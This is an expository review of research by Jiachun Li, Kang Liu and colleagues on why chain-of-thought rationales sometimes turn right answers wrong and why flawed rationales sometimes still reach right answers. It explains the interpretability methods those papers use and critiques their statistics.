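# Jiachun Li, Kang Liu and colleagues on errors and faithfulness in chain-of-thought reasoning

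## The two papers and the tools they use

Chain-of-thought (CoT) prompting asks a language model to write out its reasoning before answering a question. This reasoning, or rationale, often improves the answer, but two problems can arise. A model that answers correctly when asked directly sometimes gives a wrong answer after writing a rationale. A model also sometimes reaches the right answer after writing a faulty rationale. Jiachun Li, Kang Liu and colleagues at the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences have written a paper on each problem. *Focus on Your Question!* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2024) calls the first problem "toxic CoT" and attributes it to information from the question failing to reach the later text. On the second, *Towards Better Chain-of-Thought* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025) argues that a model can compensate for a faulty rationale by recalling the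 missing information from the question while predicting the answer.

### Effectiveness and faithfulness

A CoT prompt may just ask the model to think step by step, or it may include worked examples to imitate. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of the first kind from an algebra test. The question asks what percentage of a fictional population owns at least four televisions, if 30% own a television and 24% of those owners have at least four. The model wrote that 24% of 30% is 7.2% and chose that option.

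Effectiveness is the accuracy a model gains by writing such rationales instead of answering directly. In *Focus on Your Question!*, Llama2-13B, an open model from Meta with 13 billion parameters, averaged 59.8% on five commonsense tests with direct answers and 60.4% with rationales. The gain of 0.6 points is a net figure, because the rationales corrected some answers and made others wrong.

A rationale is faithful if it "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction", a definition that Lanham and colleagues take from earlier work. The television rationale and its answer are both correct, but this does not show that the rationale produced the answer, because the model might have reached 7.2% before writing any of the rationale.

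Lanham and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, edited rationales to test whether the model's answers depended on them. In one test, they cut a rationale off after each sentence and asked for an answer at that point. In another, they inserted a mistake and let the model continue from there. When they changed 24% to 20% in the television problem, the model went on to calculate 6% and picked a wrong option, so in that case the answer did depend on the text. In two more tests, they replaced the rationale with rows of dots or reworded it.

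Across eight multiple-choice tests, how much rationales improved accuracy was only loosely related to how much the answers depended on them. The two measures agreed on AQuA, a set of algebra problems, where rationales raised accuracy from 28% to 43% and changed more than 60% of answers. They also agreed on easy school science questions, where accuracy was 96% with or without rationales and they changed fewer than 10% of answers. But on LogiQA, a logic test, accuracy rose by just one point, although only AQuA's answers depended more on the rationale. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a text, accuracy fell by almost five points, yet the answers depended on the rationale more than they did on four tests where accuracy rose.

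*Towards Better Chain-of-Thought* uses a cruder sign of unfaithfulness, a mismatch in quality between the rationale and the answer: either a right answer with a poor rationale or a wrong answer with a good one. This standard is easy to apply because the rationale can be compared with the dataset's own correct reasoning (the gold rationale). But it misses the case that most worried Lanham and colleagues, in which a model settles on the right answer first and then writes a correct justification that played no part in reaching it. Since the rationale and answer match, the standard counts this case as faithful.

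### Authors and publication history

Li is the first author of both papers. *Focus on Your Question!* appeared in August 2024 in the proceedings of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) conference in Bangkok. It has eight authors, seven from the Chinese Academy of Sciences group and one, Daojian Zeng, from Hunan Normal University. Yubo Chen and Jun Zhao are the corresponding authors, so the paper's claims are the group's rather than Liu's alone.

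The group first posted the other paper on 29 May 2024 as *Large Language Models are Bridging Reasoners*, revised it in March and May 2025, and published it under its present title that July in Findings of ACL 2025, a companion series to the main conference proceedings. By then, Jiexin Xu, Huaijun Li and Xiaojian Jiang of China Merchants Bank had joined as authors.

Liu works on natural language processing, information extraction and question answering, according to his staff page at the Institute of Automation, Chinese Academy of Sciences. He received his doctorate there in 2010 and has held the senior rank of researcher since November 2019.

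Between the first version of the 2025 paper and its revision, Li and Liu worked on a closely related gap, between stating a rule and applying it. In *MIRAGE*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) showed models a few examples of a hidden rule and asked them both to state the rule and to answer a new case. On the simplest list problems, OpenAI's GPT-4o stated the rule correctly 41% of the time and answered the new case correctly 68% of the time. Liu has since studied, without Li, whether rationales help with images. That paper, *Look Light, Think Heavy* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), found that rationales help with mathematical and scientific problems but can make models worse at counting objects in a picture.

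### How one stretch of text affects another

Lanham and colleagues treated the model as a black box, changing the input text and recording the output. Li, Liu and colleagues wanted to see what happens between input and output, which requires some knowledge of how the network works.

The models in both papers are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a long list of numbers for each one, its hidden state. The text passes through a stack of layers, 40 of them in Llama2-13B. Each layer updates the hidden state at every position by adding two terms:

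new state = old state + attention term + MLP term

The attention term adds information from the hidden states at other positions. The MLP term (for multilayer perceptron, a small neural network inside the layer) transforms only what is already at a position. Attention is therefore the only way one token can affect another, and at each position it uses only the hidden states at that position and earlier ones.

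In CoT prompting, the usual order is question, rationale, answer. The question can influence the answer indirectly, through the rationale, because the model draws on the question as it writes the rationale. It can also influence the answer directly, because the question stays in the input and the model can draw on it again when producing the answer. Both papers try to measure how much influence passes along each path, and they call the result "information flow". This is a score for how strongly one stretch of text influences another, rather than an amount of information in bits, and its meaning depends on the tool used to compute it.

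All of these tools need access to a model's internals, so they can't be used on closed models such as GPT-4. *Focus on Your Question!* probes Llama2-13B and Baichuan2-13B, a Chinese open model of the same size.

### Attention weights

The simplest measurement uses attention weights, which the model already computes. Each layer has many attention heads working in parallel. For every position, each head divides its attention among the positions available to it, and the weights are the shares, which add up to one. Li and colleagues add up the weights between question tokens and rationale tokens, divide by the length of the rationale, and compare the results for a correct and a faulty rationale for the same question.

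Attention weights show which positions a head draws from, but not what information it takes or whether that information affects the output. A head can give a large share of its attention to a token that contributes almost nothing. After a few layers, the hidden state at a question token also contains information from earlier tokens, so the weight on that position doesn't measure attention to that word alone.

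A rationale's length also affects how much attention the question receives. Attention shares add up to one, so the question has to share attention with every new token of the rationale. Later tokens in a long rationale therefore tend to give the question a smaller share, regardless of the rationale's content, and dividing the total by the rationale's length does not remove this effect.

### Integrated gradients

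An attribution score estimates how much a number inside the model contributes to the model's output. A quick way to calculate it is to multiply the number by the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when that number changes slightly. The estimate is exact if the output changes in a straight line as the number goes from zero to its actual value. If the output follows a curve, the estimate can be inaccurate because the gradient measures the slope only at the end point.

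Integrated gradients, the method behind the scores in both papers, averages the slope over the whole climb. It scales the number w from zero up to its actual value, averages the gradient of the output F along the way, and multiplies the average by w. In practice a computer takes the average over m separate steps:

score = w × ∫₀¹ F′(αw) dα ≈ (w/m) × [F′(w/m) + F′(2w/m) + … + F′(w)]

For f(x) = x² at x = 3, the output is 9 and the gradient, 2x, is 6. Gradient times input is therefore 18, twice the output. But as x goes from 0 to 3, the gradient rises evenly from 0 to 6, so its average is 3. Multiplying this average by the input gives 9, exactly the change in output over that range.

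The papers use 20 steps. For x², the gradients at those steps are 0.3, 0.6 and so on to 6.0. They add up to 63, and multiplying by 3/20 gives an estimate of 9.45. This is 5% above the true value of 9 because each gradient is taken at the upper end of its step, where the slope is steepest. For this function the relative error is one divided by the number of steps, so 100 steps would give 9.09. In a real network the error depends on the shape of the curve, but the example shows why even a rough average can be far better than a single slope.

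*Focus on Your Question!* studies attention weights and takes as its output the model's loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token. To measure the flow from question to rationale in one layer, Li and colleagues score every pair of a question token and a rationale token, add up the scores, and divide by the number of sentences in the rationale. A rationale with long sentences has more pairs per sentence, which can raise the result for reasons unrelated to content.

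The group also discards the sign of each score before adding up the heads. If one head pushes the loss up by 2 and another pushes it down by 2, they count as a flow of 4 instead of cancelling out. A high flow therefore means that the link matters to the prediction, but the question may have either helped or hurt.

The method also doesn't test what would happen if the link were missing. It does run the calculation with the attention weights scaled down, but only to collect slopes, and the bottom of the scale, where the weights under study are all zero, never occurs in normal use. *Towards Better Chain-of-Thought* nevertheless describes a high score between a statement in the question and the answer as "causal relevance". A more cautious reading is that the prediction is sensitive to that link. Testing whether the model would have answered differently without the link requires an experiment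 that removes or damages it.

### Causal tracing

*Focus on Your Question!* contains an experiment of that kind, which its authors adapt from work by Kevin Meng and colleagues on how language models store facts. They apply it at the moment when the model has finished its rationale and is about to pick an option. First they run the model normally and record the probability P of the option it picks. Then they run it again, adding random noise to the output of one attention or MLP component at the positions of one part of the text, and record the new probability P* of the same option. The noise is strong, with three times the normal spread of the hidden embeddings in the dataset. The score, which they call the direct effect, is the relative fall:

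direct effect = (P − P*) / P

If noise on the question cuts an option's probability from 0.8 to 0.2, the direct effect is 0.75. The effect is zero if the probability doesn't change and negative if it rises. Because the effect measures the relative fall, a drop from 0.2 to 0.05 also scores 0.75, even though the probability falls by only 0.15 instead of 0.6. The group repeats the test layer by layer for four parts of the text (the question, the answer options, the rationale and the last token before the answer) and averages the results over many cases.

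This is the only one of the three tools that intervenes on the model, so only it can directly support a claim about cause. If noise at a position makes the chosen option much less likely, the choice depended on something at that position, but the test cannot identify what. Heavy noise may also disrupt the calculation in ways that simply removing information would not. Low scores are harder to interpret than high ones, because the same information may also reach the answer through another position or a later layer, so damaging one copy has little effect.

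P is the probability of whichever option the model picked, right or wrong. The group's comparison of correct and spoiled answers therefore shows how much the question supported a right answer compared with a wrong one. Weak support for a wrong answer is consistent with the idea that information was lost before the model answered. It is also consistent with the model having the information but giving more weight to something in the rationale.

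## Why writing out reasoning can turn a right answer wrong

In *Focus on Your Question!*, Li and colleagues give a formal definition of toxic CoT, in which a right direct answer turns wrong after a rationale. Write q for the question, o* for the correct answer and M(q, P) for the model's answer under prompt P. With a direct prompt P_d and a CoT prompt P_c, the definition is:

M(q, P_d) = o* and M(q, P_c) ≠ o*

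One of their examples is a multiple-choice question about the status of the bald eagle. The model's direct answer, "protection", is right. When it writes a rationale first, it writes that the bald eagle is a symbol of America and then picks "america". This is rationale drift, in which the rationale is true but no longer addresses the question. Another example asks what people make out of metal, and the model's direct answer, "instruments", is right. Its rationale is that metal goes into tools and machines, yet it then picks "metal fabrication shop". This is answer drift, in which the final answer does not follow from a sound rationale.

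The group took 1,000 questions from each of two commonsense tests and sorted the toxic cases by hand. In Winogrande, the task is to choose which of two names fills a blank, such as who failed to study if a test was hard for Samuel and easy for Randy. CommonsenseQA (CSQA) has everyday questions with five options. Logical inconsistencies, either between question and rationale or between rationale and answer, appeared in 71 of the 90 toxic cases on Winogrande (79%) and 48 of 89 on CSQA (54%). Factual mistakes accounted for 16 cases on Winogrande and 17 on CSQA. Another 21 CSQA cases (24%) came from faulty questions with several acceptable options or none, so it is unclear whether the rationale did any harm in those cases.

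The paper doesn't report how many of the inconsistent cases were rationale drift and how many were answer drift. The percentages in its later test of the fixes are consistent with samples of 31 and 23 on Winogrande, and 30 and 13 on CSQA, so the evidence on mechanism seems to come from only dozens of cases.

### How often rationales spoil answers

The toxic rate expresses the problem as a share of errors. For a method f, let W_f be the questions that the model gets wrong with that method, and C_d the questions that it gets right directly:

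toxic rate = |C_d ∩ W_f| / |W_f|

Over five commonsense tests, an average of 37% of Llama2-13B's wrong answers with CoT prompting were on questions it had answered correctly without CoT. Li and colleagues describe this problem as a crucial bottleneck. The figure does not account for questions on which a rationale turned a wrong answer right.

We can use the paper's figures to work out how often rationales turned right answers wrong and how often they turned wrong answers right. On Winogrande, Llama2-13B scored 57.1% when answering directly and 56.7% with rationales. Its toxic rate, the share of questions it got wrong with rationales that it had got right directly, was 43.1%. It got 43.3% of questions wrong with rationales, so the rationales turned right answers wrong on 18.7% of all questions. That leaves 38.4% that it got right both ways. The other 18.3% that it got right with rationales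 must have been questions it got wrong directly.

The table shows the same calculation for all five tests. The last two columns are calculated from the paper's figures and do not appear in the paper itself. SIQA covers social situations and PIQA covers practical tasks.

| Test (options) | Direct accuracy | Accuracy with rationale | Toxic rate | Spoiled, share of all questions | Rescued, share of all questions |
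|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winogrande (2) | 57.1% | 56.7% | 43.1% | 18.7% | 18.3% |
| CSQA (5) | 66.8% | 69.9% | 28.8% | 8.7% | 11.8% |
| HellaSwag (4) | 45.3% | 45.4% | 34.8% | 19.0% | 19.1% |
| SIQA (3) | 68.2% | 67.3% | 37.3% | 12.2% | 11.3% |
| PIQA (2) | 61.6% | 62.7% | 41.3% | 15.4% | 16.5% |

On average, writing out a rationale turned about 15% of the answers from right to wrong and slightly more from wrong to right, so the changes almost cancelled out.

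Zero is also the wrong baseline for the toxic rate, because a model that is imperfect both with and without a rationale can be expected to get some questions right directly but wrong with a rationale. If the two answers were independent, direct accuracy would be the same on the questions that CoT got wrong as on all questions, so the toxic rate would equal direct accuracy, which is 57.1% on Winogrande. The actual rate is lower because the two answers tend to agree.

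Lucky guesses add to the rate as well. A model that reliably answered 14% of Winogrande questions correctly and guessed at random between the two options on the rest would also score about 57%. If it guessed again after each rationale, half of its errors would count as toxic. Guessing alone could therefore produce a rate of 43%. Li and colleagues do not report how often a second direct answer, from a reworded prompt for example, is wrong when the first was right. That figure would be needed to show that the rationale causes the errors.

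Their hand count doesn't quite match the reported rate on Winogrande either. If rationales spoil 18.7% of Winogrande answers, 1,000 questions should contain about 187 toxic cases, but the group found 90. The group doesn't explain the gap. On CSQA the numbers agree, with 89 found and about 87 expected.

The paper also gives an average toxic rate of 33% for "the black-box model", OpenAI's GPT-3.5. This looks like a copying mistake. The average most likely belongs to Baichuan2-13B, since all five rates behind it are identical to that model's rates in another table. A third table shows that GPT-3.5 does produce toxic cases, but at different rates: 48.8% on Winogrande instead of 34.8%, and 30.3% on SIQA instead of 37.5%.

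### The question's influence on the rationale

Li and colleagues suspected that a rationale drifts because the model draws too little on the question while writing it. In the eagle example, the rationale mentions "bald eagle" but leaves out "status". To test their explanation, they needed a correct rationale for the same question to compare with the drifting one. They gave the model the right answer, asked it for a reason, and removed faulty results by hand.

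They used integrated gradients to measure the flow from the question to each rationale, layer by layer. In Llama2-13B and Baichuan2-13B, and on both tests, the flow was lower for the drifting rationale, with the widest gap near layer 15. Attention weights showed a similar pattern. In most heads the correct rationale had the stronger link to the question, and the difference was again largest around layer 15. The paper calls these layers shallow, although layer 15 of 40 is more than a third of the way up.

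Giving the model the answer is a confound. A rationale that starts from a known answer may refer back to the question more often because it has to connect the two. The model also would not have written this text without being given the answer, so it may predict the text less well. Since the score comes from the slope of the prediction loss, poorly predicted text could get a higher score regardless of its content.

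The group therefore added a control. They took questions on which the model had already reasoned correctly, had it write a new rationale with the answer supplied, and measured the change:

change = flow from question to new rationale − flow from question to original rationale

If the hint alone raised the flow, it should also do so for the control questions. The change peaked around layer 15 and was larger for the drifting questions than for the control questions, so the hint does not explain the whole gap. But the control is imperfect, because the original and new rationales for a control question are both correct and may be nearly the same text, while the new rationale for a drifting question has to reason differently. The extra flow could still come partly from the unfamiliarity of that text.

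Even a clean gap would not show whether low flow causes drift. A drifting rationale has by definition wandered from the question, and a rationale that never mentions status will depend less on the word "status", so low flow may just be another measure of drift. One way to find out is to push the model towards the question as it writes and see whether it drifts less. Part of the proposed fix attempts this.

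### The question's influence on the answer

In answer drift, the rationale is sound, so the failure comes in the last step. Li and colleagues studied it with causal tracing, adding noise inside the model and recording how far the probability of the chosen option fell. Noise in the first layer's attention output, at the positions of the question and the options, had a large effect when the answer was right but little effect when it had drifted. The effect of noise in the MLPs did not differ consistently between right and drifted answers. Integrated gradients supported the attention result, showing that less information flowed from the question to the last token before a drifted answer. The group concludes that the attention layers, not the MLPs, lose information from the question.

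The noise experiment is good evidence that drifted answers depended less on the question, but weaker evidence about where in the network that dependence was lost. Every later layer builds on the first, so noise added there disturbs all later processing of the question. A large effect in layer 1 may therefore reflect the question's influence across the whole network, not anything particular to that layer.

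The right and drifted answers also came from different questions, which may differ in difficulty or in how sure the model was. A low score doesn't necessarily mean that information was lost. In the metal example, the authors suggest that the model copied "metal" from the rationale, where the word appears often. Information from the question may have reached the answer intact but influenced it less than the repeated word did.

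### Distraction by worked examples

The worked examples in the prompts may also have contributed to the drift in the rationales. Li and colleagues used prompts with five worked examples but did not measure their influence. Yan, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Take Things Out of Context*, argue that fragments of the examples distract the model. In one case, Llama-3-8B took the figure of 160 quarters per jar from a worked example and used it in an unrelated problem.

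They ran the model 45 times on the 1,319 problems of GSM8K, a test of grade-school maths, with a different worked example each time. It got 146 problems right every time and 52 wrong every time. On the other 85%, it was right only some of the time, although the method for writing a rationale stayed the same. If a new example can be enough to turn a right answer wrong, some cases counted in the toxic rate may be due to the change of prompt from the baseline rather than to the reasoning.

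Yan and colleagues then read 180 errors on problems that the model usually solved. The model had copied from the example in 17, miscalculated in 41, taken a wrong step in 57 and fallen into repetition in 65. After tracing ten errors of each kind, they attributed about 60% of the errors to distraction. That share doesn't apply to CoT errors in general, because they had picked problems that were sensitive to the choice of example.

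Their remedy stops the model, as it writes, from attending to tokens in the examples that attend mostly to themselves and so have taken in little context. In Llama-3-8B this blocked about 16% of the example tokens, and accuracy rose from 40.9% to 46.9% on AQuA, from 71.2% to 74.3% on CSQA and from 70.3% to 71.2% on GSM8K. The 70-billion-parameter version gained 1.3 points on CSQA and almost nothing on the two maths tests. Blocking the examples entirely also reduced distraction, but the model became less accurate on problems it had always solved and wrote a rationale before its answer less often.

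Yan and colleagues also criticise earlier work, including *Focus on Your Question!*, for tracing only the answer step, since an example can affect the answer through the rationale. This is only partly fair, because Li and colleagues traced the rationale as well. The two explanations are compatible, because attention that goes to an example is not available for the question. A weak link to the question could therefore result from strong attention elsewhere. The gain on CSQA suggests that distraction affects commonsense questions too. But Yan and colleagues never compare CoT with direct answers, so their results can't show how many toxic cases distraction explains.

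### Easy and hard questions

On commonsense tests, writing out reasoning turns about as many right answers wrong as it corrects, but it helps much more in mathematics. In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) pooled 1,218 comparisons from 110 papers. CoT added 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, 12.3 in mathematics and 6.9 in logic. On everything else, accuracy averaged 56.8% with CoT and 56.1% without. They also tested 14 models and found little or no difference on Winogrande, CSQA, SIQA and PIQA, four of the five tests in the toxic CoT study.

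In *Towards Better Chain-of-Thought*, Li and colleagues propose that difficulty explains the contrast between maths and commonsense tests. They collected ten direct answers to each question and sorted the questions into five levels by the share of right answers, from above 80% for the easiest level to below 10% for the hardest. CoT helped a lot on the two hardest levels, but on the two easiest it did little and sometimes lowered accuracy. By this measure, the maths tests consisted mostly of hard questions and the commonsense tests mostly of easy ones.

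The sorting produces much of this pattern by itself. Where direct answers are already more than 80% right, a rationale can raise accuracy by less than 20 points but lower it by more than 80. The reverse holds where direct answers are less than 10% right, since accuracy can then rise by more than 90 points but fall by less than 10. Suppose rationales were worthless and the model chose randomly between Winogrande's two options after writing one. Accuracy would drop to 50% on the easiest questions and rise to 50% on the hardest, so CoT would appear to help with hard questions and hurt with easy ones.

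A fairer test would compare, at each level, the share of wrong answers that rationales make right with the share of right answers that they make wrong. In the coin-toss case, both shares would be 50% at every level.

Sprague and colleagues suggest instead that writing helps a model carry out and keep track of symbolic steps. They had models first turn a problem into a formal plan, then either answer straight from the plan or work through it in writing. The plan alone did not account for most of the gain. On MMLU, a broad exam, as much as 95% of CoT's benefit came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or the response. If they are right, a rationale may not help much with a commonsense question, even one the model finds hard, because there is nothing to calculate.

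Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) avoided the circular sorting in *When More Thinking Hurts* by using the difficulty levels supplied with a set of maths problems, which don't depend on the model. Accuracy peaked at about 1,500 tokens of reasoning on easy problems and at about 8,000 on the hardest. This fits the difficulty claim, although it compares long reasoning with short reasoning, not with direct answers. Some of the paper's other figures contradict each other. On 60 competition problems, the paper reports 79 changes from right to wrong and 24 from wrong to right beyond 12,000 tokens. That would cut accuracy by more than 90 points, but the reported drop is 0.9.

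### Reasoning models

Llama2-13B dates from 2023 and had no special training in long reasoning. Newer models have this training, and some let the user switch reasoning off, so researchers can repeat the toxic CoT comparison directly. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) did this in *Thinking in a Crowd*, using 6,828 science questions. Reasoning raised the accuracy of Qwen3-8B from 86.4% to 96.2% and that of Hunyuan-7B from 70.1% to 83.1%. It turned a wrong answer right on 10.9% of all questions for Qwen and 20.5% for Hunyuan, and a right answer wrong on 1.05% for Qwen and 7.5% for Hunyuan.

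Zhao and colleagues don't calculate toxic rates, but their figures imply 28% for Qwen and 44% for Hunyuan. Hunyuan's rate is above Llama2-13B's average of 37%, even though reasoning raised Hunyuan's score by 13 points and Llama2's by less than one. Qwen's rate is about the same as Llama2's on CSQA, yet reasoning turned only about an eighth as many of Qwen's right answers wrong. The toxic rate can stay high even as errors become rarer and reasoning does less harm, so the share of all questions where reasoning turns a right answer wrong is a better measure of that harm.

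Zhao and colleagues classified the answers that written reasoning had turned from right to wrong. Two of the most common faults were dwelling on a secondary aspect of the problem, which resembles rationale drift, and using a rule where it didn't apply. Another category, sound reasoning followed by a wrong final answer, is close to answer drift.

Reasoning also turned few right answers wrong in the one comparable test of a larger model. In *Large Decision Models*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters on rule-based decisions. It scored 87.5% when it answered directly and 96.8% when it reasoned first. Where the two answers differed, the reasoned one was right 90% of the time, which implies that reasoning turned only about 1% of all answers from right to wrong. They also found that reasoning can lower accuracy at judging whether one statement follows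 from another.

Smaller models are similarly uneven. Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, compared reasoning models of 3 to 9 billion parameters with ordinary models from the same families. On maths problems, the reasoning models were more than twice as likely to reach the right answer despite a flaw in their reasoning. On LogiQA2, a logic test, they did so in 11.1% of flawed responses, compared with 24.5% for the ordinary models.

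A model can also reach the right answer partway through its reasoning and then switch to a wrong one. In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) cut off the reasoning of five image-reading models after each step and made them answer. On MMStar, a visual test, the model VL-Rethinker scored 62.7% without reasoning and 63.0% with its full reasoning. It would have scored 76.7% if it had stopped at its first right answer each time.

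No real system could do that, since it would have to know the right answer to know when to stop. Each extra stopping point is also another chance for a lucky guess. But luck probably doesn't explain all of these losses, because they were more common on open-ended questions (24%) than on multiple-choice ones (11%), where guessing is easier.

Newer models have a problem similar to answer drift. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) describes reasoning models that change their final answer under adversarial pressure even though their reasoning stays correct. It attributes this to the step from reasoning to answer, where the model also attends to the surrounding conversation. The cause is therefore too much influence from other text, rather than the weak influence of the question that Li and colleagues blame for answer drift.

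## Why a wrong rationale can still end in the right answer

A model can also reach the right answer after a flawed rationale, which is the reverse of answer drift. Li and colleagues try to explain this in *Towards Better Chain-of-Thought*. One of their examples is a logic puzzle whose correct proof needs two statements from the puzzle's text, "Gary is quiet" and "All round, quiet things are not blue". The model's rationale leaves both out, but its final answer is right.

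### The consistency test

Li and colleagues treat mismatches, in which only the rationale or only the answer is right, as a sign of unfaithfulness. They checked 50 cases by hand on each of six tests, using Llama2-13B for the 2024 version of the paper and Llama3.1-8B for the 2025 version. Two of the tests, ProofWriter and ProntoQA, consist of logic puzzles like the one about Gary, in which the question supplies the facts and rules for the proof. The table shows the mismatches and, calculated from the same counts, how many wrong rationales came before a right answer.

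| Test | Llama2-13B: mismatches | Llama2-13B: right answers after wrong rationales | Llama3.1-8B: mismatches | Llama3.1-8B: right answers after wrong rationales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0 | 0 of 39 | 1 | 1 of 9 |
| AQuA | 7 | 7 of 47 | 1 | 1 of 25 |
| ProofWriter | 28 | 23 of 32 | 7 | 7 of 36 |
| ProntoQA | 20 | 19 of 27 | 17 | 17 of 23 |
| Winogrande | 13 | 6 of 27 | 2 | 1 of 15 |
| SIQA | 0 | 0 of 19 | 0 | 0 of 10 |

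By this test, unfaithful rationales are mainly a problem in logic puzzles, but the answer format also affects the counts. GSM8K answers are numbers, so a model that has reasoned badly is unlikely to be right by luck. AQuA questions have five options, and guessing after each of Llama2-13B's 47 wrong rationales would give about nine right answers, more than the seven the group found. ProntoQA answers are either true or false. The two models together gave 36 right answers after 50 wrong rationales, and guessing would give about 25. Luck could account for many of these mismatches, though probably not all.

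On ProofWriter, Llama2-13B gave the right answer after 72% of its wrong rationales, but Llama3.1-8B did so after only 19%, so the newer model's answer was usually wrong when its rationale was.

A right answer after a wrong rationale doesn't prove that the model answered without using the rationale. Suppose the model leaves the rule about quiet things out of its rationale, still concludes there that Gary is not blue, and copies that conclusion as its answer. A strict checker would mark the rationale wrong and the answer right, even though the answer came from the rationale.

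Agreement doesn't prove that the rationale mattered, either. In *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?*, one of the papers from which Li and colleagues take the test, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3.5 long addition problems and replaced its rationales. Accuracy was 78.2% with the model's own working, 76.8% with correct working and 76.4% with random errors in the numbers, so the working made almost no difference. Accuracy fell to 22.8% when they instead added a sentence to the prompt that suggested a wrong answer, which shows that the prompt was shaping the answer.

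Bao and colleagues call this structure a "common cause" because the prompt produces both the rationale and the answer, without any link between the two. On GSM8K, the same model did depend on its rationale. Its accuracy rose from 74.2% to 100% with correct reasoning and fell to 1.8% with corrupted numbers.

### Which part of the rationale matters

In the 2024 version, Li and colleagues tried to link faithfulness to the parts of the rationale that influence the answer. In what they call centralized reasoning, the answer draws mainly on the end of the rationale. The influence of each step, plotted in order, stays low and then climbs in a J shape, as on GSM8K. In distributed reasoning, the answer draws on many steps and the curve is U-shaped, as on ProofWriter.

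The type depends on the model as well as the task, since SIQA changed type when the group moved from Llama2-13B to Mistral-7B. Early steps can also matter even when the curve is J-shaped. A maths rationale often ends by stating the result, which the model then only has to copy, but the model may have needed every earlier step to work out that result.

The 2025 version drops the two types. It keeps the curves but uses them to explain effectiveness instead of faithfulness. Its new score, the monotonicity of information flow (MIF), is a rank correlation between a passage's position in the rationale and its influence on the answer:

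MIF = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

n is the number of passages, and dᵢ is the difference between a passage's position and its rank when the passages are sorted from least to most influential. Suppose five passages have influences of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.9. Only the third and fourth are out of order, each by one place, so MIF is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. A U-shaped series such as 0.8, 0.3, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9 scores 0.3.

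Li and colleagues found higher scores on tasks where rationales improve accuracy more. The curve rose most steeply on GSM8K and stayed nearly flat on ECQA, a version of CSQA with written explanations. They conclude that a rationale tends to help when its influence on the answer grows as it proceeds. However, the score may partly reflect how people and models write up different tasks, because a calculation puts its result last, while a commonsense rationale can mention the chosen option anywhere.

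### What the rationale leaves out

The proposed explanation for right answers after flawed rationales has three steps. In the Gary puzzle, the model first writes a rationale that leaves out "Gary is quiet". This rationale then passes less information to the answer than a complete one would. Finally, the model recalls "Gary is quiet" directly from the question as it produces the answer.

The 2025 version measures all three steps. It reports the second step only for Llama3.1-8B, but repeats the first and third measurements on Llama2-13B and Mistral-7B, which the group used in the 2024 version. In that earlier version, the group also counted omissions on ProofWriter puzzles that need only one reasoning step. In 43 of 100 cases, the rationale was incomplete but the answer was right.

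For the first step, the 2025 version uses information gain, which measures how much the question Q helps the model predict the rationale C:

IG(C, Q) = H(C) − H(C | Q)

H(C) is the model's uncertainty about the words of the rationale when it can't see the question, and H(C | Q) is its uncertainty when it can. The phrase "Gary is quiet" should have a high gain, because seeing the question makes it much easier to guess. In the television problem, a model that has already written "24% of 30% is" can work out 7.2% without the question, so "7.2%" has a low gain.

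In 200 cases from the two logic tests, information gain was lower for the mismatched rationales than for correct rationales with correct answers. This is nearly true by definition, because a correct proof repeats premises from the question, and the question makes those premises easy to predict. The finding confirms that the flawed rationales left premises out but doesn't explain why.

When Li and colleagues compared tasks, they found that information gain was lowest in maths, where rationales help most, and highest in commonsense tasks, where rationales help least. They infer that a useful rationale adds information that the question lacks. Within the logic tests, however, they treat high information gain as a sign of faithfulness.

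The two readings are compatible if the right amount of gain depends on the task. A logic puzzle supplies its premises, so a rationale that strays from them has probably left something out or made something up. Solving a maths problem requires calculating new numbers, so a rationale that only restates the question doesn't help. Comparing right and wrong rationales within maths would test this idea, but the paper makes that comparison only for logic.

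Low gain is also a poor measure of new information. H(C | Q) measures what the question leaves open, whereas the gain can be low just because H(C) is low. In the television example, the model can predict 7.2% from the preceding words whether or not it sees the question.

The published formula has another problem. Entropy should average over every word the model could write next, but the formula uses only the term −p log p for the word it did write. This term is small for both very unlikely and nearly certain words. If the question raises a word's probability from 0.001 to 0.9, the formula gives a gain of about −0.09, even though the question makes the word far easier to predict. The problem disappears if the group's code sums over all possible words. If the code follows the formula literally, the scores are hard to interpret in either comparison.

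### How the answer might recover it

The second and third steps use integrated gradients. For each word of the answer, Li and colleagues score every word of the input, set negative scores to zero and divide the rest by the highest score, then average the results over the words of the answer. On both logic tests, correct rationales with correct answers had higher scores than the mismatched ones, which the group takes as evidence that a flawed rationale passes on less information.

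Because each score is divided by the highest score, this result is linked to the third step. Suppose a word in the rationale has a raw score of 2 and the strongest word in the input has 4, so the scaled score is 0.5. If the score of a statement in the question then rises to 8, the rationale word's scaled score falls to 0.25, even though its raw score is still 2. The second and third steps could therefore describe the same change.

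To test recall, the group ranked the statements in the question by their influence on the answer, then checked whether the top few included the statement missing from the rationale. This happened more often in the mismatched cases than across all cases, and more often than with statements chosen at random.

The important comparison would be with cases where the rationale and the answer were both wrong. If recalling the missing statement corrects the answer, that statement should rank high when the answer is right and low when it is wrong. Such cases would be easy to find, since Llama3.1-8B produced 29 among the 50 ProofWriter cases that the group checked by hand, but the paper only includes them in the average. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether "Gary is quiet" ranks high just because the puzzle asks about Gary.

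Bao and colleagues provide some evidence that the prompt can influence the answer directly, even when the rationale contains everything necessary. On ProofWriter, they gave GPT-3.5 the correct rationale and reworded the instruction, and accuracy fell from 78.2% to 61.2%. The experiment can't show which part of the prompt mattered, and it doesn't show the model recovering a missing premise.

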